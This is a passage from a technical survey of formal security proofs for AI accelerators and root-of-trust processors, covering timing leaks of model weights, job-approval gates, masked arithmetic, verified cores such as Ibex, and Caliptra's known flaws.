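The most direct result comes from *Security Risks in AI Accelerators* (Ali, Deutschmann and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether an attacker can learn a model's parameters (its weights and biases) from how long the accelerator takes to answer. The attacker in the threat model can choose the inputs and time the answers, but can't read the parameters. The work is part of DI-EDAI, a German government-funded project on open-source AI hardware. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Machine Learning Systems Made Open-Source*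 (Tahoori, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and gives the results.

The proof compares two copies of the accelerator that receive the same inputs but may have different parameters. Each copy signals when it has finished, and the solver searches for inputs and parameters that make the two signals arrive at different ticks. If none exist, an observer cannot learn anything about the parameters by timing the answers.

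A neural network takes a great many ticks to run, which makes the proof difficult, so the researchers made three versions of it. The first covers the whole computation, and its formula has to describe both copies at every tick. The second covers one layer of the network at a time. If both copies start a layer together and the layer's duration doesn't depend on the parameters, they also finish it together, so the formula only needs to be long enough for the largest layer. The third covers a single tick.

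They tried all three on two kinds of accelerator. The first was a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The second kind was generated by FINN, a tool from AMD's researchers that builds a custom circuit for a particular network. In these accelerators, data flow from one layer's circuit to the next.

| Design | Whole computation | Layer by layer | Single tick | Does time depend on the parameters? |
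|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic array | timed out | 90 min | 3 min | yes |
| FINN, 6 layers | 90 min | 11 min | 1 min | no |
| FINN, 9 layers | out of memory | 16 min | 1 min | no |
| FINN, 12 layers | out of memory | 24 min | 1 min | no |
| FINN, 15 layers | out of memory | 31 min | 2 min | no |
| FINN, 18 layers | out of memory | 40 min | 2 min | no |

The leak in the systolic array came from exit branches, which let a network give its answer after an early layer and skip the remaining layers if that answer is already clear enough. *A Holistic and Open-Source Approach to Efficient, Secure and Reliable AI Hardware* (Sotiropoulos, Frombach and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as an optimisation to save power. But whether an answer is clear enough depends on the parameters as well as the input, so the running time depends on both.

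To see how an attacker could use this, suppose a network multiplies its input by a secret whole number *w* and exits early if the result is at least 100. The attacker tries one input after another and finds that 20 leads to an early exit but 19 doesn't. Since 20*w* is at least 100 and 19*w* is less than 100, *w* must be 5. In a real network, each measurement depends on thousands of parameters or more, and the attacker learns far less from it. The proof establishes only that the time can depend on the parameters, not how many queries a theft would take.

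The researchers reported the behaviour to the accelerator's developers. Holding back every answer until a fixed time would keep the energy saving but lose the speed gain, and someone measuring the chip's power use could still see when it finished computing. Commercial hardware can have similar leaks. The timing of AMX, the matrix unit in some Intel server processors, can reveal what share of a network's weights are zero.

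### Why a single tick can be enough

Induction lets a proof about one tick cover a computation that takes thousands, as in the proof for the toy scratchpad. For example, an imaginary accelerator might process one weight per tick and add the result to a running total. A counter *n* tracks how many weights it has processed, and the accelerator finishes when *n* reaches 1,000.

The solver starts from an arbitrary tick and assumes only that the counters in the two copies are equal. The weights and running totals can differ in any way. One tick later, each counter has gone up by one, so they are still equal. The counters are also equal after a reset, so they stay equal for the whole run and both copies finish at the same tick. The solver proves this without following 1,000 ticks or computing any products.

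With an early exit added when the running total reaches 100, the solver can choose the same *n* for both copies but a total of 99 in one and 100 in the other. The second copy finishes and the first doesn't, so the proof fails and the solver returns these values.

Like interval property checking, this method starts from any state, so it can't miss a leak of the kind it checks for, but it can raise a false alarm about a state that never occurs. For example, perhaps no real weights could produce totals of 99 and 100 at the same *n*. For the systolic array, however, the layer-by-layer version also found the leak, which the exit branches explain.

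The method is also much faster for designs like FINN's because it can separate the control logic, which sets the order and timing of operations, from the data. Arithmetic is hard for solvers, but they need to analyze very little of it if the control logic doesn't depend on the results. This separation doesn't hold for accelerators that skip zeros or exit early, because their control logic depends on the data.

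The FINN results are proofs for runs of any length, but they cover only the time at which the accelerator finishes. The threat model excludes an attacker who can watch the accelerator's power use. Each proof covers one generated circuit rather than FINN itself, so a circuit for a different network needs its own proof, which takes only a minute or two.

### Who may start a job?

A different kind of proof concerns the commands that reach an accelerator. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that sits between a processor and a matrix-multiplication accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. To start a job, software normally writes 12 values to the accelerator's registers, including the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes and finally a start command. The accelerator then runs whatever is in its registers, whether or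 not the values belong together.

Checking each write separately doesn't prevent unapproved jobs. In a software model, El-Hadedy combined the first few writes of one approved job with the remaining writes of another. Every write was valid, but 8,000 of 11,000 attempts started a job that nobody had approved. In the other 3,000, the two jobs had the same remaining writes, so the combination was identical to the first approved job.

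WADJET instead approves whole jobs. A separate trusted computer encrypts the 12 writes and attaches a sequence number and a tag. The tag is a check value that covers both the writes and the number, and only someone with the secret key can compute it. The gate decrypts the job into a holding area, then checks the tag and checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted. It writes to the accelerator's registers only after both checks pass and it has recorded the number as used.

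The proof covers 33 properties of the gate's RTL, plus 72 checks on individual words in its buffers. Open-source tools proved all of them by induction in about 15 seconds. Among other things, the gate never writes to the accelerator without a valid tag, never accepts the same job twice, and never lets the software change a job while checking it. These results hold for every sequence of inputs, including writes that arrive while the gate is busy.

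El-Hadedy also tested the properties themselves, which is good practice because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. For example, a gate that never starts any job meets the requirement never to start an unapproved one. A bounded search confirmed that El-Hadedy's gate can reach all six of its outcomes, including a successful start. El-Hadedy then put 12 faults into the design, one at a time, and the proof failed for each.

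The proof replaces the encryption circuit with a black box that may output anything. This makes the proof quick and means that the gate follows its rules whatever the circuit does. But if the circuit wrongly accepted a forged tag, the gate would start the forged job. The evidence that the encryption works comes from standard test values and experiments. In tests on real hardware with a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to submit an altered or repeated job. It added about 10 millionths of a second to each job.

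The proof does not cover some important conditions. The processor must have no other path to the accelerator's registers, which El-Hadedy established by inspecting the map of the chip's connections. Untrusted software must also be unable to reset the gate, because a reset erases the record of used approvals.

The specification also lets software drop a job and continue with the next, because the gate doesn't require consecutive sequence numbers. El-Hadedy classifies this as denial of service, which the threat model excludes. But if, on another accelerator, job 7 clears a buffer and job 8 sends the buffer's contents to a user, software that drops job 7 could cause a leak using only approved jobs in the approved order. The composition attacks in the draft SL5 standard work similarly. Requiring consecutive numbers would prevent this leak, but a single lost job would then stop all later ones.

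### Masked arithmetic, up to four bits

Masking can protect a chip against an attacker who measures its power use or radiation, which timing proofs don't do. DI-EDAI examined whether existing open-source tools could verify masking in neural network hardware.

The multiplier uses arithmetic masking, which splits a secret into shares that add up to it. With 4-bit numbers, for example, the circuit could store the weight 11 as 14 and 13, because 14 + 13 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 16. A network reuses its weights, so the circuit picks new shares before each multiplication. Multiplying two masked numbers takes four partial products, because each share of one must be multiplied by each share of the other. The circuit adds fresh random numbers to these products before combining them, so that no wire depends on the secret.

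Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested two verification tools, SILVER and PROVER, on this multiplier and on a masked sigmoid unit. The sigmoid function, which many networks apply after a layer, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The stricter of their two probing tests also accounts for glitches, which are brief changes in a wire's value before it settles.

| Circuit and test | SILVER | PROVER |
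|---|---|---|
| 3-bit multiplier, with glitches | 220 s | under 1 s |
| 4-bit multiplier, without glitches | 2.5 s | under 1 s |
| 4-bit multiplier, with glitches | over 24 hours | 2 s |
| 5-bit multiplier, without glitches | too large | too large |
| 4-bit sigmoid, with glitches | 71.5 s | 1 s |
| 8-bit sigmoid, without glitches | too large | too large |

"Too large" means that the tools could not handle the circuit on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Both tools represent the circuit as a decision diagram, a graph that branches on the value of each input bit. This lets them determine the exact probability of every combination of values on the probed wires, but the graph can grow exponentially. A masked 5-bit multiplier has 20 input bits for its shares, not counting the random numbers, and multiplication is known to be hard to represent in this form.

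Two masked circuits that are secure separately can leak when connected, so verifying small circuits doesn't prove that a larger one built from them is secure. Tahoori and colleagues warn about this for layers with different kinds of masking. SILVER can check three stricter definitions that help engineers combine circuits safely. Checking each one took more than an hour for the 3-bit multiplier with glitches, and there are no results for four bits. PROVER is faster but can't check these definitions.

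A third tool, COCOALMA, uses a SAT solver and an approximation. It reported a leak in the masked multiplier, which the other two had proved secure, so the researchers judged the tool unsuitable for this work. SILVER and PROVER don't support stored state or control signals, and they can't process loops. The basic unit of most accelerators contains a loop, because it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The researchers had to convert such units into equivalent loop-free circuits before checking them.

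So far, the automatic proofs about masked accelerator arithmetic cover nothing larger than a single very small multiplier. These proofs are about the netlist, and the researchers have not yet measured a physical device to check whether the masking works there.

### A guaranteed limit on switching

The same project used formal methods against attackers who cause voltage dips. Several customers can share one FPGA in the cloud, and before loading a circuit, the provider would like to detect whether it switches too many wires at once. The standard tool for estimating power use doesn't help much because it estimates the average, while an attack depends on the peak.

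Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead use a model checker to find the largest number of bits that can change at once. One way is to propose a limit, say 5,000 bits per tick. If the tool finds a run in which 5,200 bits change, the limit was too low, and that run is a concrete counterexample. If the tool proves the limit, no input can exceed it. Repeating the check with higher or lower limits eventually gives the exact worst case, which the provider can then compare with a threshold for its hardware.

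The paper describes the method but gives no limits or run times for particular accelerators, so it's hard to say how well it scales. A provider would also have to choose the threshold by experiment, because the limit is on bit changes, not power.

### What the NVDLA study did and didn't prove

Hasan and colleagues used simulation to find that NVDLA's configuration module doesn't check who sends a request. Language models produced the list of things to protect, the threat model and the plan for five tests. The study surveys formal verification in general but contains no formal proof about NVDLA, which would be an attractive target for one because NVIDIA designed it and published its source code.

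No proof was necessary for this finding. A single forwarded request shows that the module has no check of its own, and the source code confirms this, since the "ready to accept a request" signal is permanently on. Proof would be useful after a repair. Hasan and colleagues suggest adding the sender's privileges to each request and accepting the request only if they are sufficient. Simulating a few dozen more requests would be weak evidence that such a check always works, because a 50-bit request can take about 10^15 values even without a field for the sender. A model checker could cover all of them, in every order in which they might arrive. This looks well within the reach of current tools, because the property is a simple rule about single runs and the module contains little arithmetic.

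### Proofs that an accelerator computes correctly

Functional proofs about accelerators are more advanced than security proofs. *TensorLift* (2026) automatically extracts a description of what each instruction does to whole matrices from an accelerator's RTL, then proves that this description agrees with a more detailed, bit-level model. It did this for 13 parts of VTA, an open-source accelerator, across all four modules that process data.

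The processing elements in a systolic array are identical, so a proof about one, which took about 25 milliseconds, applies to all of them. In a 128 by 128 grid, that one proof covers all 16,384 elements. Security proofs could use the same shortcut for anything that happens entirely inside one element, but they would also have to cover the circuits that connect the elements and control when they start.

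*Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network* describes Trojans (malicious changes to hardware) planted for the study in a small circuit that recognises handwritten digits. Random simulation was poor at exposing them, but formal verification found them.

Even open GPU designs mostly rely on simulation for verification. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) tests Vortex, an open-source GPU, by comparing it with a reference model while both run the same programs. The main configuration has one core that runs four groups of four threads. The Vortex project also maintains the reference model, so the two could share a mistake, and the testers had to check the model as well. Vortex cannot raise an error when a program contains an illegal instruction. Someone would have to decide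 what it should do with such programs before proving that it handles them securely.

### How far is this from a data-centre GPU?

One of the largest designs with a recent two-copy proof is a secure unit that Tan and colleagues used to test their model checker. It decrypts numbers, computes with them and encrypts the results. One copy has about 600,000 gates, or 2.4 million transistors assuming roughly four per gate. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has about 140,000 times as many transistors.

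| Design | Size | Security result |
|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | 4-bit inputs | Proved secure against probes, including glitches |
| Floating-point multiplier | About 9,000 gates | Fixed running time, proved only for the first 15 ticks |
| WADJET's gate | 6,685 stored bits, including the encryption circuit | Proved to release only whole, approved, unused jobs, if the encryption works |
| Secure unit | About 600,000 gates | Proved to have a fixed running time for restricted inputs |
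| FINN accelerator | 18 layers | Proved to have a running time that doesn't depend on the parameters |
| Rubin GPU | 336 billion transistors | No published proof |

This comparison overstates the difficulty in some ways and understates it in others. Much of a GPU consists of copies of the same circuits. Rubin has 224 processor blocks, and a proof about one could cover the others, as in a systolic array. Large parts of the chip are memory, and a proof can often represent a whole memory by a single arbitrary word. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, as the floating-point multiplier shows.

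The parts that are not copies, namely the caches, memory controllers, schedulers and links between chips, are more worrying. All the processor blocks share them, so one user's data can affect another's timing through them. Proofs about separate blocks would not cover these effects. Tan and colleagues write that earlier formal security work "does not scale to real-world designs". Their own improvements are large but do not yet extend to anything like a GPU.

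A GPU also needs a different theorem from a FINN accelerator, because it runs any program its users send rather than one fixed network. If a program takes longer when some weight is zero, its running time depends on that weight no matter how good the chip is. The theorem would therefore have to be a leakage contract, perhaps one for programs that keep secrets out of their branches and memory addresses. There seems to be no published proof of such a contract for a GPU.

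### What do chip makers publish?

Chip makers publish much more about their security features than about how they verify them. According to Asad and Grunseid's summary, NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to protect the model's weights, the user's prompts, the intermediate results and the answers while they are on the CPU, on the bus, in the GPU's memory and on the links between GPUs. NVIDIA advertises this as "strong hardware-based security". Each of these guarantees could be stated as a formal property, but NVIDIA has apparently not published such a specification or a proof that its hardware meets one.

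NVIDIA does use formal methods. According to AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era*, NVIDIA writes some of its most critical software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, and proves that this software is free of run-time errors and that its root-of-trust programs meet their specifications. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it has an interest in this account. It also mentions selected firmware for small processors that work alongside the GPU, and Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) adds the unchangeable code that starts the chip. These proofs cover programs and assume that the processor executes instructions correctly.

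There are also signs of security proofs about circuits. NVIDIA has advertised for a *Formal Verification Lead* to verify its chips' security features with "the latest formal techniques". Candidates need at least eight years in hardware security and experience with problems such as leaked or corrupted keys. NVIDIA probably checks for such problems formally, but an outsider can't tell which properties it has proved, about which chips or under what assumptions. It is also unclear how often the checks are complete proofs rather than bounded searches.

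Proofs about arithmetic are routine in chip design. *The Next Frontiers of Formal Verification*, an industry slide deck that includes a talk by NVIDIA's Yeung, describes specialised tools for these proofs as widespread in processor, GPU and AI designs. The motive is correctness, since an error in a multiplier would affect every customer.

Marvell's *Security Verification in Practice* (2026) is a rare account of a company's own security checks before manufacture. Marvell, which designs chips for data centres, ran two kinds of analysis on a subsystem that consists mostly of control logic. One scans the source code for suspicious patterns, and the other tracks the flow of information. The scan flagged comparisons that proceed one bit or byte at a time. If a circuit compares a password this way and stops at the first mismatch, the time it takes reveals how much of a guess was right. Such a scan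 finds known kinds of mistake with little effort, but it can't rule out mistakes that aren't on its list.

Other types of accelerator have had even less scrutiny. Islam and colleagues report that security research has concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to TPUs. They also describe the security of newer chips for language models, such as Groq's, as unexplored. Accelerator security has no standard tools or test designs, so published results are hard to compare.

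For commercial AI accelerators, there seems to be no published proof of any of the following properties of the circuits:

- One user's program can't read data that another user's program left in the scratchpad, registers or main memory.
- The host can't read protected memory, including during a reset or a change of mode.
- Running time doesn't reveal weights or user data, for programs that follow stated rules.
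- Everything confidential that leaves the chip is encrypted, and the keys never leave it.
- The chip starts only firmware and programs that have passed its checks.
- An attestation report always describes the firmware that is really running.
- Power use and radiation don't depend on the secrets.

Some of these are much closer to being proved than others. The last would require masking almost all of a GPU's arithmetic, and the tools currently fail at five bits. Several of the rest depend mainly on control logic and on the small processors that hold the keys. These designs are smaller, and researchers have already proved considerably more about them.

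## What has been proved about the security processors inside such chips?

The small processors that start a chip, hold its keys and sign its attestation reports are much easier to prove secure than the accelerator around them. Ibex, the processor core of the open-source root of trust OpenTitan, has about 13,000 lines of source code. These processors also have only a few jobs, so some proofs about them extend from a short specification down to every wire and clock cycle.

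### Does the processor follow its instruction set?

A proof about firmware is worth little if the processor carries out the firmware's instructions wrongly. Ibex uses RISC-V, an open instruction set with an official definition in Sail, a language for stating exactly what each instruction does. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proves that CHERIoT-Ibex, a variant of Ibex that Microsoft designed for small embedded devices, matches a Sail definition of its instructions.

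CHERI replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability combines an address with permissions and the range of memory that a program may reach through it. A program can make a new capability from an old one only by narrowing the range or removing permissions. If a mistake in the circuit lets a program widen the range, that program can reach other programs' data.

The theorem is that if the core and the Sail definition start in matching states and receive the same inputs, they send the same sequence of reads and writes to memory forever. The core also never gets stuck if memory responds within ten ticks and an interrupt arrives whenever the core waits for one.

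The Sail definition executes one instruction at a time, while the core works on several at once, so comparing them is awkward. The researchers wrote a compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog, the language of the core's RTL, so that a commercial model checker could run the definition alongside the circuit. When an instruction finishes its main stage, the definition computes the correct result, which then moves through the pipeline with the instruction. Whenever the core changes a register or sends a memory request, the tool compares the change or request with the stored result. The researchers also proved that nothing alters the registers between instructions. Most of the proofs use *k*-induction, and the researchers found almost all the invariants by hand, from counterexamples that began in unreachable states.

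They found about 30 bugs, nearly all in the CHERI extensions, and four of these let capabilities grow. In one bug, the circuit checked that a 4-byte access stayed below the top of its range, *t*, by comparing the address with *t* − 4. When *t* was 0, the subtraction wrapped round to 4,294,967,292, so the check accepted addresses outside the range. Another bug occurred when a program jumped outside its permitted range and an interrupt arrived before memory had responded. The core then saved the illegal address without the usual check, which could move the bounds of the saved capability. Intensive simulation would have found some of the bugs, but many of the subtler ones appear only when several instructions interact.

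The theorem does not cover multiplication, division, debug mode or errors on the memory bus. It also uses a modified Sail definition, which the researchers relaxed in a few places where the original was stricter than the RISC-V standard. Finally, it assumes that every capability the core loads from memory is well formed. The core never writes a malformed one, but a faulty device that writes directly to memory could, and an accelerator has many circuits that write to memory.

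Ploix and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary Ibex, including the circuit that decides which regions of memory a program may use. Although Ibex had already been through extensive conventional testing, they found a bug in it too. After one kind of instruction changed the protection rules, the core still checked the next instruction against the old rules.

lowRISC, the organisation that maintains Ibex, has since reproduced the Ibex proof with free tools, including the rIC3 model checker. According to lowRISC's *Open source correctness proof for Ibex*, the proof has about 900 properties, takes less than 45 minutes on a good machine and runs automatically as part of the core's development. Anyone can repeat it, including a rival state that doesn't trust lowRISC or a commercial toolmaker. Ploix (2026), in *COSMIC verification*, describes similar end-to-end proofs for a larger core,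 CVA6-CHERI.

lowRISC argues that every security property of RISC-V now holds for Ibex as well, apart from some minor caveats. That is a strong result for rules about access, but RISC-V doesn't specify how long an instruction takes. The timing weakness that *VeriCHERI* found is in the same CHERIoT-Ibex core that Ploix and colleagues verified. It resembles Meltdown, a well-known attack in which a processor briefly uses data that the program has no right to read, and it could in principle reveal a little about any word in memory. The core can have this weakness and still satisfy the theorem, which covers the content and order of memory requests but not their exact timing.

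### Devices that reveal only their answers

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores a key and does one job with it, such as signing messages. The part of a root of trust that signs attestation reports works in much the same way. Researchers at MIT have proved that several HSMs reveal nothing beyond the outputs their specifications define, even to an attacker who sets every input wire and reads every output wire at each clock tick.

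Information-preserving refinement uses an emulator, a program that must imitate the hardware security module without access to its key. The emulator can send commands to the specification and receive its answers. From those answers alone, it must produce the same signals as the real device on every wire at every clock cycle. If it can, the signals reveal nothing more than the specification's answers do. If signing took longer for keys with more ones, for example, the emulator couldn't determine when the signature should appear, and the proof would fail.

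*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* introduced this definition and a tool called Knox, which verified three simple HSMs, including a token that generates one-time passwords. The token has 2,950 lines of Verilog and 360 lines of C and assembly, while its specification has ten lines, apart from the definition of the password algorithm. Knox compares the circuit with the specification in a single step. This is too much for a solver when the device makes public-key signatures, because one signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles.

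In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues solved this with a successor called Parfait. It has five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, the same program in assembly, and the circuit that runs it. The researchers show that each level reveals no more than the level above, and a general theorem in Rocq lets them chain these results. At the last step, the tool runs the assembly program beside the circuit and compares them every few instructions. The solver then has to solve hundreds of millions of small problems instead of one big problem at the end, which would be too hard to solve.

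The largest example signs certificates with ECDSA, a common type of digital signature, and runs on Ibex. Its 40-line specification covers 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware code. The final hardware check takes 80 hours of computing. Replacing Ibex with another small processor, PicoRV32, took the researchers two hours of work and ten new lines of proof, although the check then took 100 hours. They don't report how much work the first ECDSA proof took because they developed it together with the tools.

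Parfait's emulator is a copy of the circuit with dummy data in place of the secrets. At the end of each operation, it inserts the specification's answer. If a chip printed its key, the emulator would print the dummy key instead, and the proof would fail. This avoids the flaw in delimited release, which could accept such a chip.

A mistake in the specification is still dangerous. ECDSA needs a fresh secret number for every signature, because anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same number can compute the key. Parfait's specification derives this number from a counter that goes up with each signature. If its author had forgotten to increase the counter and the device had the same mistake, the proof would still succeed, and signatures on two different messages would reveal the key.

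The proof depends on several compilers and solvers, and on some arguments on paper that connect them. The researchers also removed one type of reset from Ibex and replaced its multiplier with a simpler one, so the theorem is about a modified version of the core in OpenTitan. The proof doesn't cover physical attacks, including measurements of power use. The verified device makes only 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 8.1 when an ordinary compiler translates the same program and 12.5 to 13.7 for two commercial HSMs. This is probably fast enough for a chip that signs an occasional attestation report.

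### One proof for all the software

*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of tools a reader has to trust. The server's only function is to flip one bit of stored state when it receives an authenticated network message, but a single Rocq proof covers all the software on the machine, from the cryptography to the network code. The final theorem refers only to machine language, so a mistake in a compiler can't invalidate it. Apart from the theorem's definitions, the reader has to trust only Rocq's small proof checker.

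This proof stops at machine language and assumes that the processor executes it correctly. An earlier project by Erbsen and others extended such a proof to the hardware of a simple embedded system. Athalye and colleagues point out that earlier proofs joining software and hardware establish a form of functional correctness but do not rule out information leaks. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) addresses one such leak, timing that depends on secrets, in programs and their compilers.

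The server proof and the Ibex proof could almost be combined, since one assumes roughly what the other establishes. Both would need to use the same definition of RISC-V, because a small difference in a single instruction could invalidate the combined proof. That definition could be written once in Sail, which can generate versions for both Rocq and model checkers. Nobody seems to have combined the two proofs yet.

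### Removing software from the trusted parts

Sequestered Encryption, the design behind the secure unit that Tan and colleagues verified, doesn't require trusting any software. Programs handle only encrypted values and send them to the unit for every calculation. The attacker can run any program and can read or change every digital signal outside the unit at every clock tick.

The unit has 14 instructions, none of which branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. Programs can still produce results that depend on an encrypted condition, using an instruction that selects one of two encrypted values without revealing which. The secure versions have between 1,412 and 12,784 stored bits. The proof assumes unbreakable encryption, a good source of random numbers and a safe way to deliver the key. It covers only confidentiality, so an attacker may still be able to swap one encrypted value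 for another and corrupt the results.

This approach suits keys and other small secrets better than the weights of a large model. The unit joins each 64-bit value to 64 random bits and encrypts them together. If an accelerator stored every 16-bit weight as a separate 128-bit encrypted value, the model would take eight times as much memory, and the chip would have to decrypt before every operation and encrypt after it.

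### Timing and speculation

Cryptographic software can avoid timing leaks only if the processor instructions it uses on secret data take the same time whatever the values are. HACL\*, the verified library that Parfait uses, assumes that hardware may reveal a program's branches and memory addresses, but not the numbers the program adds or multiplies. On Arm's Cortex-M3 processor, the time for a multiplication depends on the numbers, so HACL\* could leak a key there even though its proofs are correct.

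A leakage contract states such assumptions explicitly, and several methods check whether a core satisfies one. Athalye and colleagues report that the LeaVe tool has checked simple RISC-V processors this way at the RTL, including variants of Ibex. Contract shadow logic checks for leaks through speculation against a contract. Unique program execution checking, the method that found the Orc attack, works without a contract. Security processors are easier to check because they usually have short pipelines and little speculation, but simple cores can still leak, as Orc and the weakness in CHERIoT-Ibex show.

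Parfait instead verifies a specific program on a specific core. This needs no general contract, but engineers must rerun the hardware check whenever the firmware changes. With a contract, they prove once that the core satisfies it, then check only that each new program obeys the contract. A contract is more practical for firmware that changes every few months, while Parfait's method is well suited to boot code that never changes.

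| Proof | Covers the firmware? | Covers the processor's circuit? | Excludes timing leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex | no | yes, except multiplication, division and debug mode | no |
| Parfait | yes | yes, while it runs one program | yes |
| Erbsen and colleagues' server | yes | no | no |
| Sequestered Encryption | no software to trust | the secure unit only | yes |
| LeaVe | no | only what its timing reveals | yes, for programs that obey the contract |

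### What data-centre chips contain

Data-centre chips mostly use other designs. The most important open one is Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others develop together. Saarinen reports in *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* that its first version is already in commercial data-centre chips.

When a chip with Caliptra starts, unchangeable code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. Like the H100, Caliptra derives its signing keys from a secret in the chip and a hash of the firmware. Modified firmware therefore gets different keys and can't sign reports as the approved version.

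Caliptra uses a different core, VeeR EL2, so the Ibex proof doesn't apply to it. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification for Caliptra's RISC-V VeeR* describes testing this core by simulation. Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* lists formal proofs for the circuit that makes elliptic-curve signatures. There seems to be no published proof that VeeR follows its instruction set or that Caliptra as a whole keeps its keys secret.

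A verified core would not prevent mistakes in the firmware. Caliptra's firmware offers more than 100 commands to the rest of the chip. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in which the firmware accepted some commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address they supplied. Although the processor executed the firmware correctly, an unprivileged caller could use this flaw to read or write memory that should have been out of reach.

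NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* had already identified 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers addressed before publication. MacDonald and colleagues then used AI agents to examine Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project, and the maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's main firmware. Some are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with a physical attack. Even so, the number of bugs suggests that expert review is not enough for code on which data centres depend. Many such bugs break rules that are easy to state. Of 34 older bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, 15 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that could change between a check and its use.

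Physical leaks are a further problem. Caliptra's second version added Adams Bridge, a circuit for signatures that should resist quantum computers. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) gives its size as about 1.17 million gates and describes its masking as partial. One of its main calculations has eight layers, and the circuit masks only the first, where it splits the data into two random shares. It then recombines the shares and protects the other seven layers mainly by doing the operations in one of 64 random orders.

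Researchers have attacked the first version by measuring its power use. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) proves a theorem about when masking of this kind is secure, and shows that Adams Bridge doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it doesn't split the key into shares. This fits the results of the attacks but doesn't by itself prove that the circuit leaks, since a design can be secure without meeting those conditions. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, automated the search for places where shares come together, from the RTL down to the netlist. The designers consider some of these places deliberate trade-offs.

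OpenTitan has proofs for some parts besides its core. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* reports that researchers found a weakness by tracking how information flows through the controller for the chip's permanent memory, and that the developers fixed it. lowRISC's *A side-channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* reports formal checks of basic masked operations in the netlist. As with masked multipliers for neural networks, these results do not automatically extend to larger circuits built from these operations.

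The published evidence about the control processors in NVIDIA's GPUs concerns their software. NVIDIA's SPARK proofs assume that the processor executes instructions correctly. A proof like the one for Ibex would justify this assumption, but NVIDIA seems to have published none. The H100's GPU System Processor does much more than Parfait's signing device, so a specification for its firmware would be far longer than 40 lines. Outsiders don't know enough about the processor to write one easily. NVIDIA's work on Caliptra doesn't show how the company verifies these processors.

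### Connecting the root of trust to the accelerator

The most that a proof about the root of trust can establish by itself is that it keeps its keys secret and signs only true statements about the firmware it has measured. A customer wants to know something else, for example that the host can't read the model's weights. Four more statements have to be true before the signature implies this:

1. The control processor runs exactly the firmware that the root of trust measured.
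2. The control processor carries out every instruction correctly.
3. The firmware turns on the memory firewall before any secrets arrive, and leaves it on until they are gone.
4. The firewall blocks every path from the host to the protected memory, even during a reset.

The Ibex proof is an example of the second, and SPARK can handle statements like the third. The first and fourth concern the accelerator's own buses and memory controllers, and published proofs about those still seem to be missing.

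The statements also have to fit together without gaps. Suppose the firmware's proof assumes no reads are waiting when the firewall comes on, and the firewall's proof covers only reads that arrive afterwards. If the host sends a read one clock cycle before the firewall comes on, neither proof covers it. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity microarchitectures as root of trust* warns that verification can miss security problems in the communication between modules, even after engineers have put substantial effort into checking each module's behaviour.

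In 2025, a researcher reported a possible gap of this kind between Caliptra's firmware and Adams Bridge. The firmware checks a signature by comparing its first 64 bytes with 64 bytes from the circuit. If the circuit rejects a signature early, it returns 64 zero bytes. A forger could therefore begin an invalid signature with 64 zero bytes, and the firmware would accept it even though the circuit had rejected it and the firmware had compared the bytes correctly. Ruling this out requires specifying that an all-zero result means failure and proving that the firmware treats it that way.

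Caliptra also depends on the chip around it for things it can't fully check itself. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes these dependencies, and a proof about Caliptra would have to make an assumption about each.

| What the surrounding chip supplies | What the proof would assume | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse values at startup | They are the real values for this chip | Caliptra starts with the wrong keys or settings |
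| Reset and power signals | The accelerator loses its old permissions when Caliptra restarts | A report describes a state that no longer exists |
| A signal for debug mode | It changes before anyone gets debug access | The secrets are still there when the debugger connects |
| Physical noise for random numbers | Nobody can predict or control it | An attacker can guess new keys |
| Memory blocks for Caliptra's processor | No other circuit can write to them | Firmware changes after Caliptra has measured it |

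Caliptra's hardware and firmware must work together to erase secrets when the debug-mode signal changes. The hardware erases its secrets and alerts the firmware, which then has to start a second erasure because a calculation that was still running may have stored a new secret after the first. A proof about the hardware alone would not rule out firmware that omits this step.

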